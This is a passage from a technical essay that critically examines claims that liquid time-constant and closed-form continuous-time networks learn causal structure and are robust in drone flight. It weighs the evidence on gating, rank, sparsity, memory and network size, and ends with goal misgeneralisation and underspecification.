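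The gated unit is also closely related to the LTC. Removing the LTC's leak and letting the constant a depend on the input gives the gated equation above. *Liquid Gated Attention* (2026) derives a gate by solving the LTC equation under a simplifying assumption.

Vorbach and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They write that the gates of an LSTM can count as implicit interventions on its state, but that a direct proof is not feasible because LSTMs have no direct relation to dynamic causal models. A rough counterpart is easy to write down, however. At each step, the LSTM's memory changes by

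−(1 − forget gate) · old memory + input gate · new content

In an LSTM, the input changes the forget gate, which gives a counterpart of B, and the second product, which gives a counterpart of C. Each step also has only one possible result. These properties hardly prove that an LSTM understands causes, or that an LTC with the same properties does.

They add that, judging by the saliency maps, gating does not help causality. This fits poorly with the later drone study, where the CfC, which computes its state with a gate, flew better than the LTC network in most of the tests.

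Vorbach and colleagues also conclude that gradient descent yields a causal model, because an LTC's solution is unique and a solver can therefore retrace its path backwards to compute how each weight should change. But they say a neural ODE's path is unique and can be run backwards too, so this property cannot explain why only the LTC should be causal. Moreover, retracing a path is just a way to compute gradients from recordings, and does not involve changing anything in the forest to see what the pilot would do.

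### The state of a network and the state of the world

Even if the proposition applied only to liquid networks, it would still concern the wrong system. In brain imaging, x stands for brain activity, and researchers fit the equation to find out how the brain works. In a drone, x is the controller's internal state, and training fits the equation to reproduce a pilot's commands. B and C then describe how features from the vision head change the controller's state. These are useful causal facts about the network, but they don't show what made the pilot turn.

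Vorbach and colleagues say that NCPs are dynamical causal models and conclude that "they can learn the true causation of a given task." If "can" means only that some setting of the weights would make the network use the right cue, the statement is true, but it is equally true of an LSTM. The argument for robustness holds only if training favours that setting.

The two-cue example, in which a background signal b is always three times as strong as the target signal s during training, shows the gap. Build two LTC cells with τ = a = 1, no influence of the state on f, and no constant term:

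- The target cell has f = tanh(s).
- The background cell has f = tanh(b/3).

In the training data b/3 always equals s, so the two cells have the same f, state and output at every moment, and the same training error by any measure. C has one entry for each signal. At s = 0.5 and b = 1.5, it is (0.79, 0) for the target cell and (0, 0.26) for the background cell, and B has the same entries with a minus sign. Both cells have unique solutions and non-zero coefficients, so both satisfy Proposition 1.

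If the target moves to the left (s = −0.5) while the background stays on the right (b = 1.5), the target cell settles at −0.86 and the background cell at +0.32. If the sign of the state sets the direction of the turn, the drone steered by the target cell turns towards the chair and the drone steered by the background cell turns away from it.

The two cells differ in which entries of C are zero. Measuring these coefficients in a trained network could therefore be worthwhile, because they would show which features move its state. Vorbach and colleagues' proof establishes only that such coefficients exist, which is true of both cells.

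### What it takes to identify a cause from recordings

The inputs of a drone also differ from those of a brain-imaging experiment because nobody sets the camera image independently. In a recording, each image depends on the pilot's earlier commands, which also tend to resemble the next command. Incidental features of the image can therefore predict the pilot's behaviour without influencing it.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. It learns to brake when the light is on, and drives badly. A network with the same architecture, trained on the same images with the dashboard masked, attends to pedestrians and drives well. Both networks could be LTCs, so the LTC equations alone don't ensure that a network learns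 what causes the driver to brake.

Memory can cause the same problem, since past positions reveal past actions. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic driving game that compared two networks of the same design, only one of which received the car's recent path. The network with the history predicted the recorded driving better, but it drove only about half as far (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). Liquid networks are recurrent, so they also have memory, and nothing in their design prevents them from relying on past actions in the same way.

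De Haan and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that a learner that correctly predicts how the expert responds to every intervention on the observations must have the correct causal graph, the diagram of which observations influence the expert's action. An intervention sets an observation by hand, for example by switching on the dashboard light.

Recordings alone may not reveal the causal graph. In MountainCar, a simulated task in which a car has to climb a hill, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the observations as an irrelevant feature and measured how much information each feature carried about the expert's next action. The two real causes carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits, and the irrelevant feature carried 0.65. When they accounted for the previous observation and action, the figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, so a standard causal discovery method would have concluded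 that none of the three was a cause. The method fails because the past almost completely determines the present observation, as is also common in flight.

Their own solution was to train one network to act under every possible choice of relevant features, then intervene by either trying the resulting policies in the environment or asking the expert about situations in which the policies disagreed. By trying policies, they found the correct causes in MountainCar and in a hopping-robot task within tens of episodes. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* instead uses an explicit graph of which parts of the robot's observations influence its actions. An LTC has connections between cells, but no such graph of things in the world.

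Work on differential equations gives similar conditions. *Identifiability Analysis of Linear ODE Systems with Hidden Confounders* (2024) proves when a single complete trajectory is enough to determine a linear system with hidden causes. Roughly, the trajectory must not stay within a smaller part of the space of possible states. The two cues violate a condition of this kind, because signals in a fixed ratio stay on a line and give no information about what happens off it. Researchers often assume even more. *Sign Identifiability of Causal Effects in Stationary Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2026) takes the causal structure as known and examines when the data determine even the sign of an effect.

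An architecture can contribute to causal inference when its designers state what it adds. In *Observable Neural ODEs for Identifiable Causal Forecasting in Continuous Time*, Wendland, Freitag and Kschischo (2026) prove that observational records can be used to predict how patients would respond to different treatments under several conditions. These include that each treatment considered had some chance of occurring in the records, given the patient's history, and that the patient's hidden state can be recovered from that history.

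A standard neural ODE does not guarantee the second condition, so Wendland and colleagues built one that does. On simulated cancer patients, its average error in the estimated treatment effect was 0.17 for tumour volume and 0.09 for body weight, compared with 0.53 and 2.03 for an otherwise identical neural ODE. Their networks take the treatment as an input, so a neural ODE can represent an intervention. *Identifiability and Asymptotics in Learning Homogeneous Linear ODE Systems from Discrete Observations* (2022) mentions a method by Bellot and colleagues that uses neural ODEs to discover causal structure.

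But the first condition concerns the data. If the recordings never show the target without the background, they contain no evidence of what the pilot would do in that case. No cell equation can supply that evidence, so the network has to guess, though it may guess well.

### Could the equation still help a network guess?

Vorbach and colleagues also make the weaker claim that LTCs can impose inductive biases that help a network learn causal representations. An inductive bias is meant to help a network guess well. The failure of the proof does not refute this weaker claim, because the equations could be useful for reasons their inventors have not correctly identified.

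When two cues coincide perfectly, however, the liquid equation does not affect which one the network relies on more. During training the signals enter the cell only through the sum w₁·s + w₂·b, which equals (w₁ + k·w₂)·s when b = k·s. Whatever the cell does with that sum, the error signal for w₂ is k times that for w₁, as in the linear learner. Plain gradient descent from zero therefore gives the background the same 90% share of the sum at k = 3, whether the cell is an LTC, an ordinary continuous-time cell or an LSTM.

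Vorbach and colleagues trained their networks with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight. In this example, Adam would change both weights by about the same amount, so the background would supply 75% of the sum. That figure also does not depend on the type of cell.

Real cues do not coincide so perfectly, so the equation could bias the network towards one of them. A shadow may flicker while the chair grows steadily in the image, and a cell whose speed depends on its input could respond to the two differently. The vision head might then learn different filters too. Whether this favours the chair depends on the data as well as the equation, since the background might be the steadier signal in other recordings. Only experiments can settle how often the bias helps. Vorbach and colleagues' flights are compatible with a helpful bias, but the NCP's wiring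 could also explain why it did better.

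## Which ingredient could produce the robustness

The causal argument gives no reason to single out liquid cells, yet the CfC performed better than the LSTM in the lawn and patio flight tests. The two cores differ in several ways. The CfC has a time variable and a different kind of gate, and in the drone study it also had sparse, worm-like wiring. It tends to forget faster than an LSTM, and liquid cores are often smaller than the networks they are compared with. The flight tests did not vary any of these features separately, so the evidence on each one has to come from elsewhere. For continuous time, much of that evidence comes from simple algebra.

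### Continuous time at a steady frame rate

The CfC computes its new state as σ(−f·t)·g + [1 − σ(−f·t)]·h, where t is time and f, g and h are small networks. Suppose that a camera delivers frames at a constant interval, so that t always has the same value c. The gate is then σ(−c·f). In the usual design, the last step in computing f multiplies some numbers by trained weights and adds a constant. Multiplying those weights and that constant by −c gives a network F that equals −c·f, and the update becomes

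x = σ(F) · g + [1 − σ(F)] · h

Every CfC that runs at a constant frame rate is equivalent to a cell with no time variable. For example, with t = 0.5 and f = 4, the gate is σ(−2), or about 0.12, and a cell with no time variable produces the same value if its F is −2. The factor c can still affect how quickly training changes the weights.

What remains is a gated recurrent network of a fairly ordinary kind. The GRU, as Zong and colleagues write it, also mixes two quantities:

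new state = (1 − z) · old state + z · candidate

Here z is a gate, and the candidate is computed from the input and the old state. The GRU mixes the old state with one new candidate, while the CfC mixes two new candidates, g and h. This difference could affect memory, because a GRU or an LSTM can carry old information forward nearly unchanged, while a CfC has to pass it through g or h at every step.

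The LTC also becomes an ordinary step-by-step update when the interval and the number of solver steps are fixed. At each solver step of length Δt, the LTC keeps a fraction 1/(1 + Δt·(1/τ + f)) of the old state. This fraction works like a forget gate because it varies with f. With τ = 1 and six solver steps per frame, it is 0.83 for f = 0.2 and 0.75 for f = 1. The one remaining unusual feature is that the LTC recomputes f at every solver step, so each frame goes through the recurrent connections six times.

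When timing does not matter, Hasani and colleagues set t to evenly spaced values between two numbers that the designer chooses, instead of taking it from a clock. *Leveraging Low-Rank and Sparse Recurrent Connectivity for Robust Closed-Loop Control* leaves t out and runs the CfC in discrete steps, where a time constant no longer has its usual meaning.

Continuous time itself cannot explain robustness at a steady frame rate. It may have led the designers to a useful gate, but they could have written that gate without a differential equation. The drone study supports this, since the ODE-RNN and the GRU-ODE also run in continuous time but flew worse than the LSTM on the lawn.

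### Where elapsed time helps

Results differ when inputs arrive at irregular intervals. Hasani and colleagues tested networks on streams of bits, where the task was in effect to say whether the number of ones was odd. When the bits were evenly spaced, every version of the CfC solved the task, as did an augmented LSTM and several other recurrent networks. When the bits were unevenly spaced, the CfC still succeeded but the augmented LSTM failed. The GRU-D, a conventional gated network whose memory decays with elapsed time, also succeeded.

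The same two networks, the CfC and the GRU-D, each correctly classified 95.4% of handwritten digits converted into irregular sequences, compared with 82.1% for the augmented LSTM, 81.0% for the GRU-ODE and 72.4% for the ODE-RNN. Access to the elapsed time seems to help, but a network can use it without a liquid cell or a differential equation.

Real intervals do not always help, however. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Liquid Neural Network Models for Natural Gas Spot Price Time-Series Forecasting*, predicted the next day's percentage change in the US natural gas price from the 30 most recent trading days. Their data ran from January 2015 to August 2025. They tuned the networks on the first half and tested them on 160 days from the second, which included the price shocks of 2021 and 2022. Before each test day, they retrained every network from scratch on all the earlier data. The correlations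 between predicted and actual changes were as follows:

| Network | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.10 | −0.06 to 0.29 |
| CfC, constant interval | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.23 |
| LTC, constant interval | 0.25 | 0.16 to 0.37 |
| LTC, calendar intervals | 0.10 | −0.06 to 0.30 |
| Modified CfC | 0.30 | 0.19 to 0.40 |

The CfC here always used an interval of 1, which makes it the gated network derived above, and it did no better than the LSTM. Giving the LTC the true gaps between trading days, such as weekends, lowered its correlation. Liu and colleagues also removed the previous day's price change from this version's inputs, so the drop can't be attributed to timing alone.

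Their modified CfC keeps part of its old state and discards the rest at a rate of 1/τ + |f|, so it discards faster when the signal is strong. They conclude that an input-dependent rate of change is the most important feature for this task. This may well be true, but the margins are uncertain because the intervals come from resampling one fixed set of predictions, which leaves out the variation between trained copies of a network. The best network explained only about 6% of the variance in price changes, and the LSTM predicted the direction of the change correctly most often, 55% of the time.

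The LTC network did better than the standard CfC here, but the CfC generally beat the LTC in the drone study. If one property of liquid cells produced robustness everywhere, we would expect these rankings to agree more.

### Rank and sparsity in three simulated tasks

The most careful attempt to separate the ingredients is *Leveraging Low-Rank and Sparse Recurrent Connectivity for Robust Closed-Loop Control*, by Neehal Tumma and four colleagues, including Lechner, Hasani and Rus. Recurrent weights determine how each cell's old state affects the new state of every other cell, and the researchers changed these weights in two ways.

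One was to lower the rank of the recurrent weight matrix, which is 64 × 64 for a network with 64 cells. A matrix of rank 5 compresses the old state into five numbers and then spreads these over the 64 cells, so only five independent patterns of past activity can get through. The other was to raise the sparsity by permanently deleting a random share of the connections before training.

Tumma and colleagues tested networks on two Atari games, Seaquest and Alien, and on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. For each, they trained an expert by reinforcement learning, recorded 100 of its runs and trained the networks to imitate it. They compared the CfC with an LSTM, a GRU, an ordinary recurrent network and a convolutional network without memory. For each recurrent design, they tried five ranks (1, 5, 16, 27 and full) and four sparsities (0, 20, 50 and 80%). They trained every version from three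 seeds and initialised all the recurrent weights in the same way so that differences there would not affect the comparison.

To shift the distribution in the Atari games, they blanked out the centre of the image, brightened it, darkened it, blurred it or added noise. In HalfCheetah, where the network receives measurements instead of images, they added noise, hid some of the measurements or offset them. They divided each network's reward by the expert's reward under the same shift, so a score above 1 means that the imitator got a higher reward than the expert it had copied.

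Their headline finding is that CfCs with low rank and low sparsity did best under shift. These are some of the CfC's scores:

| Recurrent weights | Parameters per matrix | Seaquest | Alien | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rank, no sparsity | 4,096 | 1.28 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Rank 16, no sparsity | 2,048 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Full rank, 50% sparse | about 2,048 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Rank 5, no sparsity | 640 | 1.12 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
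| Full rank, 80% sparse | about 820 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The headline finding doesn't fully hold for Seaquest, where the full-rank, fully connected CfC performed best of all the networks. In Alien, the same kind of CfC beat the expert with a score of 1.20 without a shift, but scored only 0.44 with one.

The comparison between low rank and sparsity is more consistent. A rank-16 CfC has as many parameters as one with 50% sparsity, and a rank-5 CfC has slightly fewer than one with 80% sparsity. In all six such comparisons, the low-rank CfC did better than the sparse one. Averaged over the five ranks, CfCs with half or more of their connections missing did worse in all three tasks than those with none missing, even though sparsity is the feature of the wiring that accounts of liquid networks usually praise. The difference was small in HalfCheetah.

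Tumma and colleagues deleted connections at random, whereas an NCP's sparse connections follow the worm's four-layer plan, so their results don't settle whether the worm-like wiring helped the drones. A direct test would be to fly drones using a CfC with dense wiring and an LSTM with the worm's wiring.

Nor do the results show that CfCs are more robust in general. Averaging each design's scores under shift over all 20 combinations of rank and sparsity gives:

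| Recurrent core | Seaquest | Alien | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| CfC | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| LSTM | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| GRU | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Ordinary recurrent network | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The CfC had a clear lead only in Seaquest. In Alien, the GRU was ahead on average, even though some GRUs and LSTMs failed almost completely. Without the five settings in which those networks scored 0.10 or less, the CfC would come last there. (The published HalfCheetah scores have two blocks labelled LSTM. The second is evidently the GRU.)

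The last row helps in judging the gate, because a CfC whose gate always gave all the weight to g would be an ordinary recurrent network. The gap between the CfC and the ordinary recurrent network therefore reflects what the gate and the second candidate add. This gap is large in Seaquest and negligible or slightly negative elsewhere.

Training luck probably explains some of the differences. At rank 16 in Alien, for example, the CfC's score fell from 1.05 to 0.30 as sparsity increased from 20% to 50%, then rose again at 80%, a pattern that is hard to attribute to sparsity alone.

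The shift also differed from a change of location. Tumma and colleagues disturbed each input with a probability of 0.1, so about nine frames in ten were normal. A network could do well if a single bad frame had little effect on its memory. On the lawn at MIT, every frame showed unfamiliar scenery.

### How a disturbance passes through the memory

To explain their results, Tumma and colleagues examine how the recurrent weights affect a disturbance that has already reached the network's state. A matrix stretches or shrinks a vector by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values are those amounts. The largest, called the spectral norm, is the most the matrix can scale a disturbance. The decay of the spectrum, their term for how quickly the other values fall off, shows how many other directions also pass a disturbance on.

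Take a memory of two cells and two possible recurrent matrices. The fast-decaying one multiplies the first cell's state by 0.9 and the second cell's by 0.1. The slow-decaying one multiplies them by 0.9 and 0.8. Both have a spectral norm of 0.9. Now let a glare of sunlight push the state off course by 0.6 in the first cell and 0.8 in the second, a disturbance of length 1:

| | Fast decay (0.9, 0.1) | Slow decay (0.9, 0.8) |
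|---|---|---|
| After one step | (0.54, 0.08), length 0.55 | (0.54, 0.64), length 0.84 |
| After two steps | (0.49, 0.01), length 0.49 | (0.49, 0.51), length 0.71 |

The disturbance shrinks faster in the first network, but both networks have the same worst case, in which a disturbance to the first cell alone would keep 90% of its size at each step.

Lowering the rank makes the singular values decay faster, since a rank-5 matrix has only five nonzero singular values. Deleting connections at random makes them decay more slowly. Tumma and colleagues found that both patterns persisted after training, and they offer this as the reason low rank helped under shift and sparsity did not. They also found that trained CfCs had smaller spectral norms than LSTMs or ordinary recurrent networks, and that the CfC's state moved through fewer dimensions during play.

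The explanation is reasonable for brief disturbances but incomplete. Tumma and colleagues leave out the convolutional layers, which process the altered image first. They acknowledge that comparing singular values across architectures is risky, because the same matrix has a different effect in an LSTM than in a CfC. They also took these measurements on the networks trained in Seaquest, the one task in which the CfC clearly led. An explanation based on the CfC's weights would be more convincing if it also accounted for Alien, where the CfC had no such lead.

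A more basic limit is that low rank can make a network's behaviour more stable without making it rely on the right cue. A matrix that shrinks the second direction shrinks everything in it, whether that is glare or the position of a chair. If training had stored the chair's position in the second cell of the example and the background in the first, the fast-decaying network would lose the chair's position almost at once and steadily retain the background.

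### Short memory and copied actions

Fast forgetting is the ingredient with the closest link to spurious cues. Tumma and colleagues measured how much a network's current state depends on its state several steps earlier, and found that this dependence fades much faster in CfCs than in LSTMs. An LSTM whose forget gate is 0.99 keeps 61% of a memory after 50 frames. A cell that multiplies its memory by 0.8 every frame keeps 11% after ten frames and almost nothing after 50.

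Hasani and colleagues list vanishing gradients among the CfC's limitations, and for tasks that need long memory they recommend combining it with an LSTM-like memory. That combination did better than the plain CfC at predicting the motion of a simulated walker (an error of 0.617 against 0.643) and on the irregular digits (98.1% against 95.4%). Tumma and colleagues, three of whom also developed the CfC, treat vanishing gradients as an advantage in control tasks. Their conference slides name spurious long-term dependencies as one of two concerns about robustness.

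The argument is that a good player of these games needs only the last few frames. If older frames also help predict the expert's action, that correlation is probably a coincidence of the recordings, and a network that can't retain information from those frames can't use it.

This fits the finding of de Haan and colleagues that an imitator given more history can match the recordings better but drive worse. Suppose a pilot repeats the previous command in 95 of every 100 frames. A network that works out the last command from its memory and repeats it will be right 95 times without using the target. A network that steers by the target but makes small errors in ten frames will be right only 90 times, so training may favour the copier. Yet the five frames the copier gets wrong are those where the pilot starts, turns or stops. If the copier flew alone, it would never begin a turn, and it would keep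 repeating any wrong command.

But the example also shows why short memory is an incomplete remedy. Fast forgetting guards against coincidences that stretch over dozens of frames, but a network only has to remember one frame to copy the last command, and a CfC can do that easily. In MountainCar, the irrelevant feature that de Haan and colleagues added was the action from one step earlier.

The networks with the least memory did not do best either. Under shift, the convolutional network without memory scored 0.58 in Seaquest, 0.67 in Alien and 0.84 in HalfCheetah. It beat the average CfC only in Alien, and only barely. In the drone study, the temporal convolutional network, which sees only a limited part of the past, almost never reached the chair. A short memory may help, but a controller still needs some memory when its view is briefly blocked or corrupted.

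Sparsity is a partial test of whether shorter memory produces the robustness, because deleting connections shortens an LSTM's memory. In Seaquest, the LSTMs' average score under shift rose from 0.68 with no sparsity to 0.77 at 80% sparsity. In HalfCheetah it rose from 0.87 to 0.89, and in Alien it fell from 0.74 to 0.69. Shorter memory helped the LSTMs a little in two of the three tasks, but the sparsest LSTMs in Seaquest still scored well below the CfC's average of 0.92.

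A more direct test could be to train and fly an LSTM that keeps its state for only the last few frames but is otherwise unchanged. If forgetting gave the CfC its lead on the lawn, this LSTM should close much of the gap.

### Whether small networks rely less on spurious cues

Developers often mention compactness and robustness together, and the two are plausibly linked. A small network has little room to store incidental detail, so it might have to learn the simplest rule that covers all the examples.

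A CfC is not inherently small, however. Liquid networks in cars and drones are compact because their designers gave them few cells and connections. In Tumma and colleagues' experiments, the CfC and the GRU, with 64 cells and 256 inputs, each had 61,632 parameters. The LSTM had about 82,000. The ordinary recurrent network was the smallest, with 20,544, but it was not the most robust.

The best-known evidence that network size affects robustness comes from image classifiers. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, studied data in which a label usually goes with an irrelevant feature. In one dataset, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. The researchers gave the exceptions extra weight in training. Larger networks then did better on average but worse on the exceptions in the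 test data.

An example suggests how that can happen. Suppose the background predicts the correct label in 950 of 1,000 training images. A large network can learn to rely on the background, memorise the 50 exceptions and reach zero training error, but it will still misclassify new exceptions. A network too small to memorise 50 images can reduce its error further only by using the bird itself. Giving the exceptions extra weight in training does not help once the large network has memorised them.

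A year later, *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, by Pham and colleagues (2021), reported a different result for ordinary training, without the extra weights. Across several families of image and language networks, larger versions did no worse on the hardest group of examples and sometimes did better. The two results are compatible because the training differs. With ordinary training, small networks already do badly on the exceptions, so there is less room for larger ones to do worse.

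The drones learned by ordinary imitation, with no extra weight on unusual flights, so the later study matches their training more closely. It gives little reason to expect robustness from a small network. A small recurrent core also doesn't shrink the vision head, which can itself pick up incidental detail. Tumma and colleagues' low-rank and sparse CfCs scored differently even when they had similar numbers of parameters, so the arrangement of the weights mattered as well as their number.

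### New comparisons with missing data

Several recent publications report that liquid networks are more robust than LSTMs, but not all of them contain independent evidence. The 2025 review by Zong and colleagues bases its case for generalisation to new conditions largely on earlier work, including work by the networks' inventors. It adds three case studies on predicting recorded human motion, damped sine waves and the condition of intensive-care patients, but none is a closed-loop test. Zong and colleagues suggest that adaptive speed may be the key to robustness. This is a hypothesis, though Liu and colleagues' results lend it some support for gas prices.

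In *Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition*, Thu, Oo and Supnithi (2026) compared CfCs and LSTMs, using the same input layers for both, on pen strokes, images of handwriting, hospital records and event-camera recordings of digits. They then removed parts of the sequences to imitate failing sensors. They report that the CfC was significantly more robust, but limit that conclusion to naturally temporal data and clinical records. For the hospital records, they also gave the networks the time since the previous measurement, which is sensible where the gaps vary.

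Being more robust than an LSTM can still leave a network fragile. Sharma (2026), in *Pulse-Driven Neural Architecture*, trained CfCs to recognise handwritten digits from their 28 rows of pixels, one row at a time, and blanked out some rows in the tests. These CfCs used a simplified formula, with a trained constant in place of h. The average accuracy of five trained copies was:

| Rows blanked out | Accuracy |
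|---|---|
| None | 97.8% |
| 5%, in one block | 94.9% |
| 15%, in one block | 48.4% |
| 30%, in one block | 28.5% |
| 20%, in four scattered gaps | 88.2% |

Four short gaps reduced accuracy far less than a single block in the middle, even though the block was shorter than the four gaps combined. This may be because the middle rows contain more of the digit, but a memory that fades or drifts while the input is blank would produce the same pattern. Adding a learned oscillation to the cells raised accuracy with scattered gaps to 92.9%, though with five copies of the network Sharma could not rule out chance (p = 0.12). The experiment shows how far a CfC's accuracy can fall, but it did not include an LSTM, so we can't tell whether an LSTM's would fall further.

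Missing data also pose a different problem from a change of scenery. A network can handle a blank row if it retains information from earlier rows. But new scenery can add misleading evidence, such as a red litter bin on a lawn, and a drone could still fly to the bin even if its network had perfect memory.

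## Whether the results show that the intended goal was learned

The drone study's published flight results make it hard to tell how often a drone flew to the wrong object. A flight could fail because the drone lost sight of the chair, kept it in view without approaching it, or flew to something else. Only the last would point to a wrong goal, and Chahine and colleagues did not count those flights separately. If a drone turned towards another red chair, the right one would usually leave the frame, so the drone would be counted as having lost its target.

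The article describes its supplementary tables as giving the number of tests and the success rates, with no mention of types of failure. Four videos also accompany it. A video can show that a drone approached the wrong object, but knowing how often this happened would require a record of every flight.

In the later study with red and blue targets, Quach and colleagues used a longer list of failures: the drone shot past the target, turned the wrong way, stayed still for too long or lost the target. But their definition of losing the target includes "approaching another visual cue", so this category also combines pursuing the wrong goal with losing sight of the target.

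### Other chairs on the patio

On the patio, the researchers set out other chairs of various sizes and colours, including red. The results at least set limits on how often each network chose the wrong one. Take only the flights that ended at some chair, right or wrong. The share that ended at the right one depends on how many of the failed flights were approaches to another chair, which could be all of them or none:

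| Network | Flights to the trained chair | Failed flights | Share of right choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| CfC | 27 | 13 | 67.5 to 100% |
| NCP | 21 | 19 | 52.5 to 100% |
| LSTM | 11 | 29 | 27.5 to 100% |

The LSTM may have flown competently to the wrong chair as many as 29 times, or it may have picked the right chair whenever it reached one and failed only through lack of skill. The ranges for the three networks overlap so much that the patio results are compatible with any ranking of how well they learned the intended goal.

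The researchers changed the scenery and added the chairs at the same time, so comparing the patio with the lawn does not show which change affected the networks' performance. From the lawn to the patio, the LSTM's successes out of 40 fell by 14, the CfC's by nine and the NCP's by two, while the ODE-RNN's rose by three. Either the brick paving and reflective structures or the red chairs could account for the LSTM's entire drop. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to fly on the patio without the extra chairs and on the lawn with them.

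The study comes closest to showing a wrong goal with the LSTM, which tended to fly away from the chair or choose another object. Chahine and colleagues illustrate two flights, in different places, in which a distractor caused an LSTM to lose its target. But flying away from the chair doesn't show a wrong goal, and heading for a distractor shows one only if the drone approaches it competently.

### Other chairs on the hike

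The hiking test also included distractors, among them two other red chairs that differed in material and build. The CfC completed 14 of 20 hikes and the LSTM six, which looks like evidence that the CfC was better at choosing the right chair. But the lawn flights, which had no added chairs, predict almost the same result. If each of the three stages were as hard as one flight on the lawn, the expected numbers of completed hikes would be

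CfC: 20 × 0.9³ = 14.6

LSTM: 20 × 0.625³ = 4.9

The distractors may therefore have made little difference to either network, and the gap between them on the hike may reflect the same difference in skill seen on the lawn. The calculation is rough because the light and distances differed and there were only 20 hikes.

The CfC's result suggests that it could tell some red chairs apart. A drone that chose at random between one right and one wrong red chair at every stage would complete one hike in eight, or two or three in 20. But the actual layout may not have offered such an even choice. A network that flew to the largest patch of a familiar red might also have done well, without using the chair's shape.

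The program that made the drone climb at each chair could not check whether it was the right chair either, because a large bright patch on the saliency map would also have triggered the program in front of the wrong red chair.

### A weak form of the right goal

The best argument for the fourth step is that the lawn flights rule out some wrong goals. In the wood, a network could have learned to fly to a gap between certain trees or a familiar patch of ground. Neither existed on the lawn, yet the CfC reached the chair on 90% of its flights there, whether the chair started on the left, in the centre or on the right. It also followed the chair when a person carried it around. In CoinRun, by contrast, the agent kept running to the right when the researchers moved the coin.

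Flying to the chair against any background is a weak form of the intended goal. Chahine and colleagues claim little more than this when they describe the task as flying to the target "regardless of the background profiles and other environmental variables". This may be enough for a user with one red chair and no other red objects nearby.

But the LSTM seems to have learned this weak form too. It reached the chair on 25 of 40 lawn flights, which would be hard to do by following trees or ground. On the other 15, it may well have pursued the same goal and failed. If so, the CfC's advantage on the lawn is mainly greater skill rather than a different goal, though that skill matters a great deal to anyone flying a drone.

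A stricter version of the intended goal is to fly to the chair and not to other objects that share some of its features. The lawn flights cannot test whether the networks learned this, because the chair was still red. During training, the researchers randomly varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of the images, but not the hue, so nothing in the chair recordings separated the chair's shape from its colour. The later tests did not separate them either. Turning the chair changed its outline but not its colour, and the curtain covered half of the chair, hiding part of its shape and colour together.

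The tests on altered recordings give a small hint about whether the networks relied on colour. The NCP performed well under changes in noise, brightness and contrast, but Chahine and colleagues report that changes in saturation hindered it. The NCP may have relied heavily on the chair's red, although changing the saturation also alters the grass and the sky. The CfC deviated least under all four changes, which could be because it relied less on colour or because it was steadier in general.

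### Turning left for red and right for blue

The flights by Quach and colleagues come closer to testing whether the network learned the goal, because at the end of each one the drone had to turn left at a red target or right at a blue one. A network that ignores the colour turns right equally often at both, so its success rates for red and blue can't add up to more than 100%.

In the simulated room, the CfC trained on 3 images per second succeeded with 64% of red targets and 96% of blue ones. These rates add up to 160%, which shows that it used the colour, because a drone that ignored colour would be expected to total at most 100%. In the real room, its rates were 25% and 85%, from 20 flights with each colour. A drone that ignored colour, always reached the target and turned right 85% of the time would be expected to score 15% and 85%. With so few flights, the CfC's results are hard to distinguish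 from those. This liquid network may have kept its ability to approach a target but lost much of the rule about which way to turn. The published rates do not separate wrong turns from lost targets, so it may also have had more trouble seeing the red discs.

The CfC trained on irregular intervals did better in the real room, with 80% for red and 70% for blue. It also passed five targets in a row on an outdoor course. A drone that ignored the colour and guessed would do that only once in 32 attempts, even if it reached every target, so this network probably used the colour outdoors.

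When Quach and colleagues moved networks from plain graphics to photographic ones, the LSTM and two of the three CfCs favoured one turn regardless of the target's colour. The CfC trained on 9 images per second succeeded with 43% of red targets and no blue ones, while the LSTM succeeded with 13% of blue targets and no red ones. Liquid cells did not reliably preserve the intended rule in this test. The three CfCs had different preferences despite having the same kind of core, so a preference found in one may not hold for others.

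### One architecture, many goals

Changing the training seed alone can change what a network pursues. The clearest evidence comes from Ramanauskas and Şimşek, who followed up the earlier finding that a maze agent trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line. They noticed that shrinking the agent's images had made the line invisible about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time, which weakened the original result. They therefore redrew the objects and used a five-by-five maze with no dead ends. These changes also cut training time per agent from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes, which let them train more than 1,000 agents.

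The study measured skill and preference separately. Each agent ran through 1,000 new mazes containing two objects, and reaching either one ended the run. A skilled agent took about four steps on average, and a random one took 96. An agent's preference for an object was the share of runs in which it reached that object first. The study treated 80% as a full preference because agents heading for a line crossed an invisible object on the way about 20% of the time.

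In one experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a green line and a yellow gem. Many went to the line and others to the gem, and they mostly kept their skill. In another, 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background. When they later faced a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the matching shape and about half the matching colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had not expected this split because the red line was visible in only one colour channel. They could not explain it.

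All the agents had the same architecture and training procedure. The seed determined their starting weights and training mazes. Some preferences were very rare. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly skilled and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A researcher who trained five such agents would have about a 1% chance of getting one like it.

These agents show that the same architecture and training procedure can produce equally skilled agents with different goals. However, they were trained by reinforcement learning in tiny mazes, and none had liquid cells, so we cannot infer from their preferences what a drone would choose.

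### Equal scores in training, different behaviour elsewhere

The general name for this problem is underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that perform equally well on new data from the training conditions. These models may behave very differently under other conditions, and arbitrary details such as the random seed determine which one the researcher gets.

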